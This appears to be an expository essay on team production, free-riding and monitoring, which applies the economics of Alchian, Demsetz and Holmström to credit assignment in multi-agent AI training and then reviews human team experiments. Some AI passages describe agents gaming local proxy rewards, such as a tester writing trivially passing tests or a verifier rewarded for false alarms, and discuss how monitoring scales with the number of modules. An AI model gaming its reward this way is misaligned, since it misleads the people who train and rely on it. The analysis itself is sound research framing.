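# Team production, monitoring and credit assignment among many cooperating AI modules

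## The problem of telling who contributed what

Team production is work in which several people make one result together and nobody can tell from the result how much each of them did. The usual example comes from *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in which two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. The weight of the load doesn't show how much each man contributed, because they lifted every crate together. If each man had loaded his own crates, counting them would have been enough to measure his contribution.

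When two men load cargo together, their employer can't work out from the total load how much each contributed. Both may have worked hard, or one very strong man may have done most of the lifting while his partner steadied the crate. An employer who pays by the load therefore pays each man for their combined work. Each man bears all the tiredness from his extra effort but shares the gain with the other, so each has some reason to hold back, which economists call shirking. Alchian and Demsetz used this difficulty to explain the business firm. Someone has to measure what each worker contributes and reward him accordingly, a task they called metering.

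Much the same problem arises in software that consists of several language models working together. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, for instance to run a program. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of four such agents for competitive-programming problems. The planner picks an algorithm and lists the awkward cases. The coder turns the plan into Python, and no other agent can change the program. The tester can run the program on a few public examples and report what failed. The reviewer can only read the program and comment. The agents share one draft, and the grade depends on how the final version does on hidden tests.

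Suppose the program passes. The planner may have found the decisive idea, or the coder may have ignored the plan and solved the problem alone. The reviewer may have caught a fatal bug or written comments that didn't help. There would be no program without the coder, but that doesn't mean the coder did all the work. If a crate takes two people to lift, removing either one leaves it on the ground. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent's contribution depends on its underlying model, its assigned role and its interactions with the other agents.

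A module here is any part of an AI system that does its own share of the work, from one block of a neural network to a whole language-model agent. The joint output is what the modules produce together, in this case the finished program.

### Policies, rewards and gradients

Most of the AI systems at issue learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number for how good the outcome was. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Usually the policy gives probabilities. In the notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state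 $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. For the coder, the state is the problem plus whatever the team has written so far, and the action is the text it writes next.

To learn is to change $\theta$ so that the expected reward, $J(\theta)$, goes up. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the expected reward rises as that weight increases. Training repeats the small step

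$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nobody can take the derivative of a unit test or of a football match, so the gradient has to come from samples. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, give the standard formula for module $i$ of a team:

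$$\nabla J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right].$$

The first factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The second, the advantage $A$, measures how much better the outcome was than usual. The module becomes more likely to repeat the action after a good outcome and less likely to after a bad one.

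Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to calculate the advantage for language models. The system attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If four attempts by a team of planner, coder and tester pass 100, 50, 50 and 0 per cent of the tests, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Under a shared reward, every module gets the full score of the joint output, so all three learn from the same four advantages. If the tester wrote a worthless test in the first attempt, training makes worthless tests a little more likely. Training also pushes the planner away from good plans if the coder botched one in the last attempt.

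*MarsRL* (2025) gives an example of this problem. A solver produces a correct solution, a verifier wrongly reports errors in it, and a corrector still outputs a correct final answer. Because the score for the whole run is positive, the verifier receives a reward for its false alarm.

A shared reward is still correct on average. Over enough attempts, useful tests will accompany good scores slightly more often than useless ones do, and the effects of chance will cancel out. But each additional teammate adds noise. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) train such a team. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer act in turn, each with its own trained policy on top of a small language model, and the only reward is the fraction of unit tests that the final program passes. They call credit for a single agent in such a team "under-determined", which is the same problem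 as in the example of the two men and the truck.

### Credit over time and credit across modules

Credit assignment means working out what was responsible for an outcome. It covers two problems, and the first is about time. A chess player who loses on move forty, for example, would like to know which of the forty moves lost the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem is severe for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair setup in which an agent used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one task. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, gives all of those tokens the same advantage, so if the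 task fails, one wrong tool call on turn three and the dozens of sensible actions after it are penalized equally.

The other problem is attributing an outcome to specific components, such as agents or parts of a network, which Saleh Abadi and Soh call structural credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues further distinguish credit to the weights of one network from credit to the members of a team. The cargo example raises only the question of who contributed, since the two men lift at the same moment and there is no order of events to sort out.

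In many AI teams, assigning credit across time also assigns it across modules. If a planner, a coder and a tester each act once, finding the decisive step also finds the decisive module. The two problems become distinct once the coder has had five turns, or two agents have worked in parallel, or a mistake by the planner does no harm until the coder builds on it. A method that assigns credit across time for a single agent may then leave credit across modules, the subject here, unsolved. The recent literature is mostly about time. Of the 56 methods for language models that Zhang classes as dealing directly with credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026, four are about teams of agents.

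Training a module also requires less information than dividing credit fairly. To improve a planner, it is enough to know which of its plans led to better programs. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), the planner writes several plans for one question, a coder with fixed weights turns them into code, and the planner learns from how the code runs. These results are enough to rank the plans, but they do not show how much of a success is due to the planner and how much to the coder, so an employer could not use them to pay each by contribution.

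### Three kinds of module

How serious all this is depends on what the modules are, above all on how the score gets back to them.

Blocks inside one differentiable network are the easy case, at least on paper. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a tiny change in any weight would change the output. Let a first block turn the input into an intermediate result $h$, let a second block turn $h$ into the output, and let $L$ be the error. The chain rule of calculus then gives the first block its own signal:

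$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

The backpropagation algorithm performs this calculation for every weight in the network, working from the output back to the input. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats it as the standard example of structural credit assignment. So each block gets its own exact gradient, even though all the blocks train on one error. The gradient describes only how small changes to the block would affect that error. If it is zero, the block may be doing its job perfectly, or nothing downstream may be using its output, and the gradient alone doesn't show which.

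That chain breaks when separate policies are trained together, such as those controlling several robots that move one load. Each policy picks an action and receives only a score in return. No derivative runs from the score back through the teammates to the module, so each policy has to rely on the noisy sampling formula. The teammates are also learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues stress that the outcome of one agent's action depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. An action that led to a high score early in training can lead to a low one later, even though the module that took it did nothing different.

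Agents that exchange text and tools are the newest kind, and often nobody has trained them as a team. The four roles in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues all run on the same commercial model, GPT-5.4, but differ in their instructions and available tools. When such a team fails, the model's weights do not change. If one agent does little, the cause lies in the model's earlier training, in the agent's instructions or tools, or in what it has read during the task. For instance, an agent may do little because it has read that another agent already finished the job, which cannot happen with a layer of a network.

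The last two kinds overlap. The team in *COSAC* exchanges text and also learns from a shared score. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a coder and a tester in the same way in *Stronger-MAS*. They try one arrangement with a separate policy for each role and another in which one set of weights plays both roles under different prompts. In the shared arrangement, whatever the tester learns also alters the coder, so it is debatable whether there are two modules or one. Findings about trained policies and findings about conversing agents may both apply to such mixed teams, but neither transfers automatically.

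### What the evidence has to settle

The first question is whether modules that learn from a shared outcome contribute too little. The cargo worker holds back because lifting is a strain and the benefit is shared. A policy feels no strain, and ordinary training has no term for effort, so the economists' reason for shirking is absent unless a designer adds a cost to the reward. Even then, the cost need not be private, meaning charged to one module's score alone. In *JADE* (2026), a planner and several executors answer questions from retrieved documents. They share one reward that combines the quality of the answer and the cost of the whole run, and only a penalty for badly formatted output falls on the module responsible. A module may also do less useful work than it could for reasons unrelated to cost. It may have learned from noise, or a capable teammate may have left it nothing to gain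 by improving. Under-contribution is a neutral term for all these cases.

The obvious remedy is to measure the modules one by one, and that raises a second question: do they then drift towards the measure and away from the work? Zhao and colleagues give agent $i$ the reward

$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{loc}},$$

where $r^{\text{team}}$ is the share of a fixed set of trusted tests that the program passes, $r_i^{\text{loc}}$ is a score for the agent's own part, and $\alpha$ (no longer the learning rate) is a weight, which they set to 1. For the coder the two terms are nearly the same thing. The tester's own score is the rate at which a program known to be correct passes the tests it writes. *MAS-OPD* (2026) scores its tester along similar lines, with 20 per cent for a well-formed test and 80 per cent for one that agrees with the problem statement.

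Checking the tests against a reference keeps the tester from being rewarded for the coder's work. But neither local score depends on whether a test catches a bug, so a test that any half-finished program would pass can earn full marks. A local proxy is a measure like this, rewarded in place of the module's contribution to the joint output. The team term in *Stronger-MAS* works against the incentive to write such tests, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the term is strong enough.

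Monitoring, which means observing what a module does rather than inferring its contribution from the result, takes more work as modules are added. With four modules, a person could read the whole transcript. Four modules form six pairs that might exchange messages, while a thousand form 499,500. Sending every message through one coordinating module leaves far fewer channels to follow, but the coordinator then has to read everything, and somebody has to monitor it too. The main questions are how fast the work grows with the number of modules, and whether methods that take less work miss what the monitoring is meant to catch.

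Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and their strength varies widely. Economic theory can show what follows if every member of a team pursues its own payoff, but this is useful only to the extent that the modules in question behave that way. Studies of human teams observe workers who get tired, and experimenters can sometimes measure each person's effort separately and compare it with what the same person does alone. But people also have pride, grudges and reputations, so results about them can at most suggest how software might behave.

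Training experiments come closest to a direct test because the researcher can fix the reward, repeat the run, and swap or remove one module while leaving the rest alone, though usually in small games or on short tasks. Experiments in which language-model agents face a stated private cost can show whether an agent holds back when its instructions give it a reason to, but not whether training would teach it to hold back unprompted. Reports on deployed groups are the main source of evidence on hundreds of agents doing real work, but they rarely have a comparison group, and some come from the company running the agents.

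## Economic theory of joint output, free-riding and the monitor

### Alchian and Demsetz's monitor

Alchian and Demsetz's explanation of the firm starts from work whose output can't be divided into a separate contribution from each worker. Suppose two workers supply inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ to produce output $Z$. If each loads his own crates, $Z$ is the sum of an amount that depends only on $X_1$ and an amount that depends only on $X_2$. If they lift together, the effect of one man's extra push depends on how hard the other is pushing, so $Z$ is no longer such a sum and $\partial^2 Z/\partial X_1 \partial X_2 \neq 0$. People still work in teams because a team can produce more than its members could separately, sometimes by enough to cover the cost of disciplining them.

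Preventing shirking requires watching the men lift, which takes time. A man who shirks might well prefer a team in which nobody shirked, including him, but he can't bring that about by working harder on his own. Competition for his job doesn't help much either, because an outsider who offered to replace a shirker would have to know which member was shirking, and would be just as tempted to shirk once he joined.

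Alchian and Demsetz therefore have one person specialize in monitoring. This monitor observes what people do, gives instructions and adjusts pay. Because the monitor can shirk too, they make him the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after everybody else receives an agreed wage. If he catches a worker idling and output rises by $100 as a result, he keeps the $100. The economist Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the general result that someone who keeps the whole residual and doesn't mind risk will choose the efficient effort even if nobody can see what he does. A monitor who dislikes risk would rather sell part of the residual, which would weaken his incentive to monitor.

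The residual is useless to the monitor unless he can act on what he sees, so he also needs the power to change one worker's pay, or replace that worker, without renegotiating everyone else's contract. He needs the right to sell his position too, because it gives him a stake in how the team will do after he leaves. For Alchian and Demsetz, owning a firm means holding these rights, and they denied that a boss has any special authority beyond them. They wrote of the employer, "He can fire or sue, just like I can fire my grocer" (quoted in Hennart, 1991, *Explaining the Swollen Middle*).

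One objection is that the workers could hire the monitor themselves, on a salary, and keep the residual. But a salaried monitor has no stake in the output, so the workers would have to watch him. In a team of ten, each would gain only a tenth of what better supervision brings in, so they would free-ride on watching the monitor instead of on the lifting. This reply is convincing for a large team, but much less so for three partners who can easily see whether their foreman is paying attention. Experimenters have since tested paid monitors in laboratory teams.

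### Holmström's theorem

Alchian and Demsetz assumed that shirking calls for monitoring. Ten years later, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied what an employer can do just by choosing how pay depends on the joint output. Moral hazard is the temptation to make less effort when nobody can observe that effort and others bear part of the consequences.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, models a team of $n \geq 2$ members. Member $i$ chooses an effort $e_i$ that nobody else observes and that costs him $c_i(e_i)$. The efforts jointly produce an output $y$, measured in money, which everybody observes. Output rises with effort, without increasing returns, and the cost of an extra unit of effort never falls as effort rises. Because only $y$ is visible to everybody, pay can depend only on $y$, so a contract is a list of shares $s_i(y)$.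 A share may be negative, meaning the member pays a fine. Member $i$ ends up with $s_i(y) - c_i(e_i)$.

Budget balance means that the shares add up to $y$, whatever $y$ is. The efforts are in equilibrium if no member would gain by changing his own effort while the others keep theirs. They are efficient if they maximize the surplus, which is output minus everybody's costs. Holmström proved that no contract with a balanced budget makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

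Suppose a team of ten produces output equal to the sum of its members' efforts, and an effort of $e$ costs the member who makes it $e^2/2$. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs $e$ at the margin, so the surplus is greatest when everyone chooses $e = 1$. The team then produces 10 at a total cost of 5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5 per member. But if each member receives a tenth of the output, an extra unit of effort brings him only 0.1, so he chooses $e = 0.1$ whatever the others do. Total output falls from 10 to 1. Each member receives 0.1 and bears a cost of 0.005, so his surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

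| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Efficient output | Surplus per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.00995 |

A hundred people with equal shares produce no more than one person working alone. Each member's effort equals his share, and the shares add up to 1, so total output is 1 however the team divides it. The example is extreme in assuming that members care only about money and effort. Unlike in Alchian and Demsetz's case, the efforts simply add up, so each member makes a distinct contribution. Members still free-ride because nobody can see those contributions.

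A cleverer contract than fixed percentages might seem to offer a way out. For contracts without jumps or kinks, a short calculation rules it out. Efficiency requires that an extra unit of effort add as much to output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

The member himself compares the cost with what the effort adds to his pay, so in equilibrium

$$s_i'(y)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

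Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(y) = 1$, which means each member receives all of the last dollar the team makes. But the shares add up to $y$, so their slopes add up to 1, and two or more members can't each have a slope of 1.

Border labels this a "fake proof" because it doesn't cover contracts with jumps, such as one that cuts pay sharply when output misses a target. The full proof does, and the ten-member example illustrates the idea. Suppose output is 9.99 instead of 10. Any one of the ten could have caused this by cutting his effort from 1 to 0.99, which would have saved him 0.00995. Nobody knows who did it, so to deter all ten, the contract has to cut members' pay by at least 0.00995 each, or 0.0995 in total. But output fell by only 0.01, and a contract that always pays out exactly what the team makes can cut total pay only by that amount.

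This argument depends on the private cost of effort, $c_i$. If effort cost a member nothing, he would gain nothing by slacking, so there would be no free-riding to deter.

### Breaking the budget

Efficient effort becomes possible if the team doesn't have to pay out everything it makes. Border gives a simple contract in which each of the ten members receives 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. When the other nine are working, the tenth nets 0.4 by working, after his cost of 0.5, and gets nothing by slacking off, so he works. The remaining 1 goes to an outsider, who also takes all the output if the team misses the target.

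The members could try to do without the outsider by agreeing to destroy the output whenever it fell short of the target. But if output came in at 9.99, just below the target, all ten would prefer to drop the agreement and share the money. Since they can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter anyone from shirking. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, treats this as the weakness of the scheme and brings in a residual claimant, an outsider who keeps the forfeited pay and so has no reason to forgive the shortfall.

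Alchian and Demsetz, like Holmström, put a residual claimant at the head of the firm, but the two theories give him different work. In Alchian and Demsetz's account he watches the team's members, and keeping the residual gives him a reason to watch well. Holmström's residual claimant needs to know only the total output. He keeps the residual because someone outside the team has to take the pay that members forfeit when they miss the target. He can't be a member himself, since a member who collected his colleagues' forfeited pay would gain by missing the target. Holmström concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships, where the workers divide everything they make.

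*The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) points out that the outsider may want the team to fail. In the example above, the outsider earns 1 if everyone works. If he secretly pays one member 0.5 to do nothing, output is 9, the other nine get no pay, and he keeps 8.5 after the bribe. The bribed member also gains, getting 0.5 instead of 0.4.

The contract also depends on everyone knowing the exact target and on effort fully determining output. *Joint Production by Many Agents*, a set of lecture slides on Holmström's model, explains that the target works because the whole team misses it if any one member slackens. When output is noisy or the target is uncertain, whether the team hits the target depends less on each member's effort, and some free-riding returns.

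Even without noise, the contract has a second equilibrium in which nobody works. If the other nine do nothing, the tenth would have to produce all 10 units alone, at a cost of 50, to earn 0.9. The 1999 article includes a contract that avoids this problem by lowering every member's pay by the full shortfall when output is below the target. Each member then gains 1 from each extra unit of effort, whatever the others do, so working is the only equilibrium. However, the fines can be large. If nobody in the team of ten worked, each member would owe 9, and people often can't pay such sums.

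A monitor can still be useful when workers might all shirk because each expects the others to. *Monitoring Teams* studies a setting where monitoring has no value if the employer only needs hard work to be one possible equilibrium. If she needs it to be the only equilibrium, more monitoring lets her achieve this at lower cost. On this view, Alchian and Demsetz were right that the monitor is important, though partly for a reason they didn't give.

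### Teams without an outsider

The theorem assumes that team members work together only once, observe only their total output and have no feelings about one another. Real teams rarely fit all three conditions, and each assumption that fails gives them another way to keep effort up.

Repeated dealing can keep the members working. Suppose the ten share output equally every month and agree that if it ever falls below 10, they will all drop to an effort of 0.1 for good. A member who cheats does best by working at 0.1. He gets 0.905 that month instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.405, but in every later month he gets only 0.095, a loss of 0.405. He will therefore keep working as long as he values all the later months together at least as much as the present one, which most people would. The threat is credible because once everyone expects low effort, low effort is the best each can do. But it punishes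 all ten for one person's lapse, and if output is noisy, a month of bad luck sets off the same collapse.

*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) studies teams that rely on such informal agreements and whose members also have private knowledge. If that knowledge is about how to produce the output, the team can reach full efficiency on its own. Some members hold shares in the output and pay the others performance bonuses in proportion to those shares. A firm with a single owner is the special case in which one person holds all the shares. If the private knowledge is instead about each member's own cost of effort, full efficiency again requires someone to break the budget.

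Colleagues can also discourage shirking by making it unpleasant. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear add a term for this pressure to each member's payoff. In the example of ten members, an extra unit of effort earns a member only 0.1, so pressure would have to make that unit worth another 0.9 to bring effort back up to 1. Guilt can do this even when nobody is watching, but shame works only if others can see who is slacking. Each member receives only a tenth of what a colleague's extra effort produces, so he has reason to leave it to others to apply the pressure. Kandel and Lazear also warn that more effort doesn't necessarily mean happier members, because living under pressure is itself unpleasant.

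A little more information may be enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The 1999 article considers two workers with output $y = e_1 + e_2$ and adds a second measure, $z = e_1 + \gamma e_2$. If $\gamma = 1$, the second measure only repeats the output. If $\gamma = ½$, then $2z - y$ equals $e_1$, so the team can pay the first worker $2z - y$ and give the second worker the rest, which equals $e_2$. Each worker then receives the full value of their own effort, and the budget balances.

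Real measures are noisy, but Holmström shows in his lecture that an extra signal still improves a contract whenever it carries some information about effort that output doesn't already contain. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for full efficiency when output has several dimensions. Two dimensions are generally enough in a team of three or more whose members each choose a single level of effort, roughly because shirking by different members then affects output in different ways.

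*How to share it out* (2017) finds that Holmström's problem has a positive solution if somebody can rank the members by effort, even with some errors and without knowing how much harder one worked than another. The ranking avoids the obstacle in the proof because when a member works less and drops in the ranking, his colleagues can receive the pay he loses, so nobody has to destroy money or hand it to an outsider.

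### Paying for what can be measured

Better measurement seems the obvious remedy in these models because workers choose only how hard to work. Actual jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write.

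In the model, a worker spends time $t_1$ on a task that the employer can measure and time $t_2$ on one that she can't. Pay is $\alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is measured performance, $\alpha$ the bonus rate and $\beta$ a fixed wage. The worker will put in a certain number of hours without any bonus and doesn't care which task he spends them on, so with $\alpha = 0$ he is willing to divide his time as the employer asks. With any positive $\alpha$, however small, only time on the measured task raises his pay, so $t_2$ drops to zero.

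Suppose a worker is happy to work eight hours, split between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The job is worth $t_1$ times $t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the hours he spends on each task. On a fixed wage he spends four hours on each, and the job is worth 16. If the employer adds a bonus of one cent for the measured task, he spends all his time on it and the job is worth 0. Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the owner does best to pay no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder is not averse to risk.

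The result is so stark because an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. When the two tasks tire the worker in different ways, the best bonus on the measured one is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more time on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, taken from the second derivatives of the worker's cost, is the amount of unmeasured work he gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the measure is noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$). If doing one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. For example, teaching grammar well might help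 pupils write better essays, and rewarding grammar scores would then do less harm.

Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to teams whose members divide their time between their own projects and joint work. If nobody can tell who contributed what to the joint work, they argue, rewarding the individual projects is dangerous because members will shift their attention to those projects. Measuring each member's separate work as a local proxy for the team's result can therefore make that result worse, even if every measurement is accurate.

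Some evidence from business fits the model. Where it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. McDonald's and Burger King paid the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profits, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties. These comparisons don't test the theory, because the companies chose which arrangement to use where. Holmström and Milgrom also mention that by 1991 most economists had dropped Alchian and Demsetz's explanation of the firm in favour of others based on bargaining and specialized assets. They bring measurement costs back into the explanation without claiming that owners are better at watching workers.

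In the model, employers have two remedies besides lower bonuses. They can restrict whatever competes for the worker's attention, for instance by banning private business during office hours. They can also split the job, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another person the rest with weak ones. Splitting isn't possible when the measurable and unmeasurable parts belong to the same action, such as the speed and the care with which someone lays a brick.

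### Shirking and cheating

A worker may neglect the unmeasured part of his job while working honestly on the measured part, but he may also fake the measure. The 1999 article models this with measured performance $x = e + m$, where $e$ is real effort and $m$ is manipulation. Effort costs the worker $e^2/2$ and manipulation costs him $\lambda m^2/2$, so a high $\lambda$ means faking is difficult. If the employer pays $\alpha$ per unit of $x$, the worker chooses $e = \alpha$ and $m = \alpha/\lambda$. The ratio of real work to faked work is therefore $\lambda$ at any bonus rate. A smaller bonus reduces both in the same proportion, so the employer cannot remove only the faking by changing the bonus.

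If a unit of real effort is worth $p$ to the employer, her best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p.$$

With $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 9$, she pays 0.9, and a tenth of what she measures is fake. With $\lambda = 1$, she pays 0.5, and half of it is fake. In his lecture, Holmström gives the real example of Wells Fargo, an American bank where powerful bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. As a young planner at a Finnish company, he had wanted to bring the market inside the firm. He now thinks such attempts are generally misguided and that strong financial incentives within firms can do great harm.

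Hennart generalises this into a choice between two ways of controlling people. Under what he calls price constraints, an employer pays for measured output and lets workers decide how to produce it. Under behaviour constraints, she tells workers what to do and pays them for obeying. Price constraints encourage cheating, while behaviour constraints encourage shirking. A fruit picker on piece rates has no reason to dawdle, but he may bruise the fruit or hide leaves at the bottom of the box. On an hourly wage, he gains nothing by padding the box but has little reason to hurry.

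The cost of price constraints is the expense of measuring output plus the losses from undetected fraud, while the cost of behaviour constraints is the expense of supervision plus the losses from undetected shirking. Hennart argues that both measuring and supervising have diminishing returns, because the first checks catch the crudest frauds and later ones cost more and find less. Relying on one method alone is therefore rarely worthwhile. Firms that mostly give orders still use some piece rates and profit targets, and buyers who mostly pay by results still send inspectors. An employer who already pays for output should add supervision only as long as the losses it prevents from cheating exceed the cost of supervisors' time and extra shirking.

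## Experiments and field studies of human teams

In Holmström's model, ten people who split their output equally produce a tenth of what they could. People in experiments and workplaces usually hold back much less, and workers in one garment factory produced more under team pay than they had under individual pay.

### A laboratory test of the monitor

In *Monitoring in Teams* (2008), a draft of an article that appeared in 2011, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach turned Alchian and Demsetz's theory into a game for students at the University of Erfurt in Germany. Each group of six students had five team members and one "observer". They stayed together anonymously for 30 rounds and couldn't talk to one another.

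In each round, each member of a five-person team received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a team project and how many to keep. The tokens he kept represented the effort that a shirker saves. The experimenters tripled the contributions. When the members split the proceeds equally, each token a member contributed returned only 0.6 tokens to him, so he did better by keeping it. But if all five contributed everything, each would end the round with 30 tokens instead of the 10 he would have if nobody contributed.

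Before contributing, each member could buy one unit of monitoring for one token, which in this game meant buying a fairer pay rule. In one version, if at least two members bought a unit, the team split half the proceeds equally and divided the other half in proportion to contributions. If all five bought one, the team divided everything in proportion to contributions. Each contributed token returned 1.8 tokens to its owner under the half-and-half rule and 3 under the fully proportional rule, so a selfish member would contribute all 10 tokens under either rule. A harder version required four buyers for the half-and-half rule.

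Members could still free-ride on the monitoring, because each would rather let the others buy it. A selfish member buys a unit only if he expects his own purchase to make the difference, and five people who can't talk have no good way to settle whose turn it is. The alternative was to let the observer decide alone how much monitoring to buy. He took 25 per cent of the proceeds, which left each member with at most 22.5 tokens, compared with 29 or 30 if the members monitored themselves successfully. (Alchian and Demsetz's monitor keeps the whole residual, so a fixed share is a simplification.)

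Every group played five rounds without monitoring, then five with each kind of monitor. Members then voted on which kind to use for the next five rounds, and voted again after rounds 20 and 25.

Without monitoring, members began by contributing about half their tokens and gave less as the rounds went on. The simple theory predicts that they would contribute nothing from the start. When the experimenters imposed one kind of monitor or the other, the members themselves bought enough monitoring to make contributing worthwhile 95 per cent of the time, and the observers only 82.5 per cent. The votes went heavily against the observer as long as monitoring was cheap:

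| Version of the game | Groups | Votes the observer won |
|---|---|---|
| Two buyers needed, one token each | 12 | 1 of 36 |
| Four buyers needed, one token each | 12 | 0 of 36 |
| Four buyers needed, three tokens each for members, one for the observer | 6 | 11 of 18 |
| Buying monitoring never pays the member who buys it | 8 | 10 of 24 |

In the two cheap versions, the teams that monitored themselves after the votes had a pay rule that made contributing worthwhile in 93 per cent of rounds. Members then contributed an average of 8.7 of their 10 tokens under the half-and-half rule and 9.9 under the fully individual one. They solved the problem of whose turn it was to buy a unit by buying more than they needed. In the version that needed four buyers, exactly four members bought a unit in only 18.3 per cent of rounds, mostly because all five did. Buying too much is a sensible precaution because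 an extra unit wastes one token, while falling one unit short can cost every member about 20.

When members had to pay three times as much to monitor, most of the votes went to hiring the observer. The groups that still preferred to monitor themselves did so successfully in almost 90 per cent of rounds and earned more than the groups that hired the observer.

The last version is the closest to Alchian and Demsetz's argument. Each extra unit of effort cost more than the one before, and the experimenters removed the thresholds, so a selfish member would not buy monitoring whatever the others did. Contributions averaged 3.72 without monitoring, 5.19 when members monitored one another and 6.51 under the observer. Only one of the eight groups chose the observer at the first vote. The other groups then bought less and less monitoring, and their contributions fell. By the third vote five of the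 eight groups chose the observer, which resembles Alchian and Demsetz's account of how a firm with a specialist monitor grows out of failed self-monitoring.

This result took some effort to produce. Grosse and colleagues had trouble finding numbers for which monitoring is never profitable for the buyer, and small changes to those numbers made it sometimes profitable. In the published abstract, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011) conclude that people usually prefer to monitor one another and turn to the specialist when that fails. This supports Alchian and Demsetz's logic but makes it less likely that free-riding on monitoring explains why most firms have bosses.

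The game also made peer monitoring easier than it is at work, because pay adjusted automatically and nobody had to confront a colleague. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thoeni ran an experiment in which people could pay to find out what others had contributed before deciding whether to punish them. Hardly anyone chose to pay less for partial information. Most of those who monitored punished people who hadn't cooperated, which made the groups substantially more efficient.

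Whether people want a monitor also depends on how well they know one another. Iacobelli and Singh (2022), in *Endogenous Institutions a network experiment*, mapped the social networks of 19 Nepali villages and had villagers play a contribution game in groups of three. Socially close groups were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a monitor than socially distant ones. In the distant groups, cooperation was up to 22 per cent higher when members chose the arrangement themselves than when the experimenters imposed it.

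### Team pay in a garment plant

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying each worker for the pieces she finished (individual piece rates) to paying for what her team finished (group piece rates). Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, although the simple theory predicts that output will fall because each worker gets only a share of what an extra piece earns.

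The earliest teams improved the most, and the gain shrank as more of the workforce joined. One explanation is that team members help one another in ways that individual piece rates discourage. A fast sewer on an individual rate earns nothing by clearing a colleague's backlog or showing her a quicker way to set a sleeve, and Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that the fast sewer will neglect such work. Another explanation is that the people best suited to teamwork joined first, in which case the early gains overstate what team pay would do for everyone else. The 14 per cent gain is net of any loss of effort, so some free-riding may also have occurred.

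Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, compared three pay schemes in an experiment with random assignment, which rules out selection. People who shared the proceeds equally produced about as much as people on piece rates, and more than people in a winner-take-all contest. So equal sharing did little to reduce effort in this setting, although people have less time in an experiment than in a job to grow tired of making up for others' low output.

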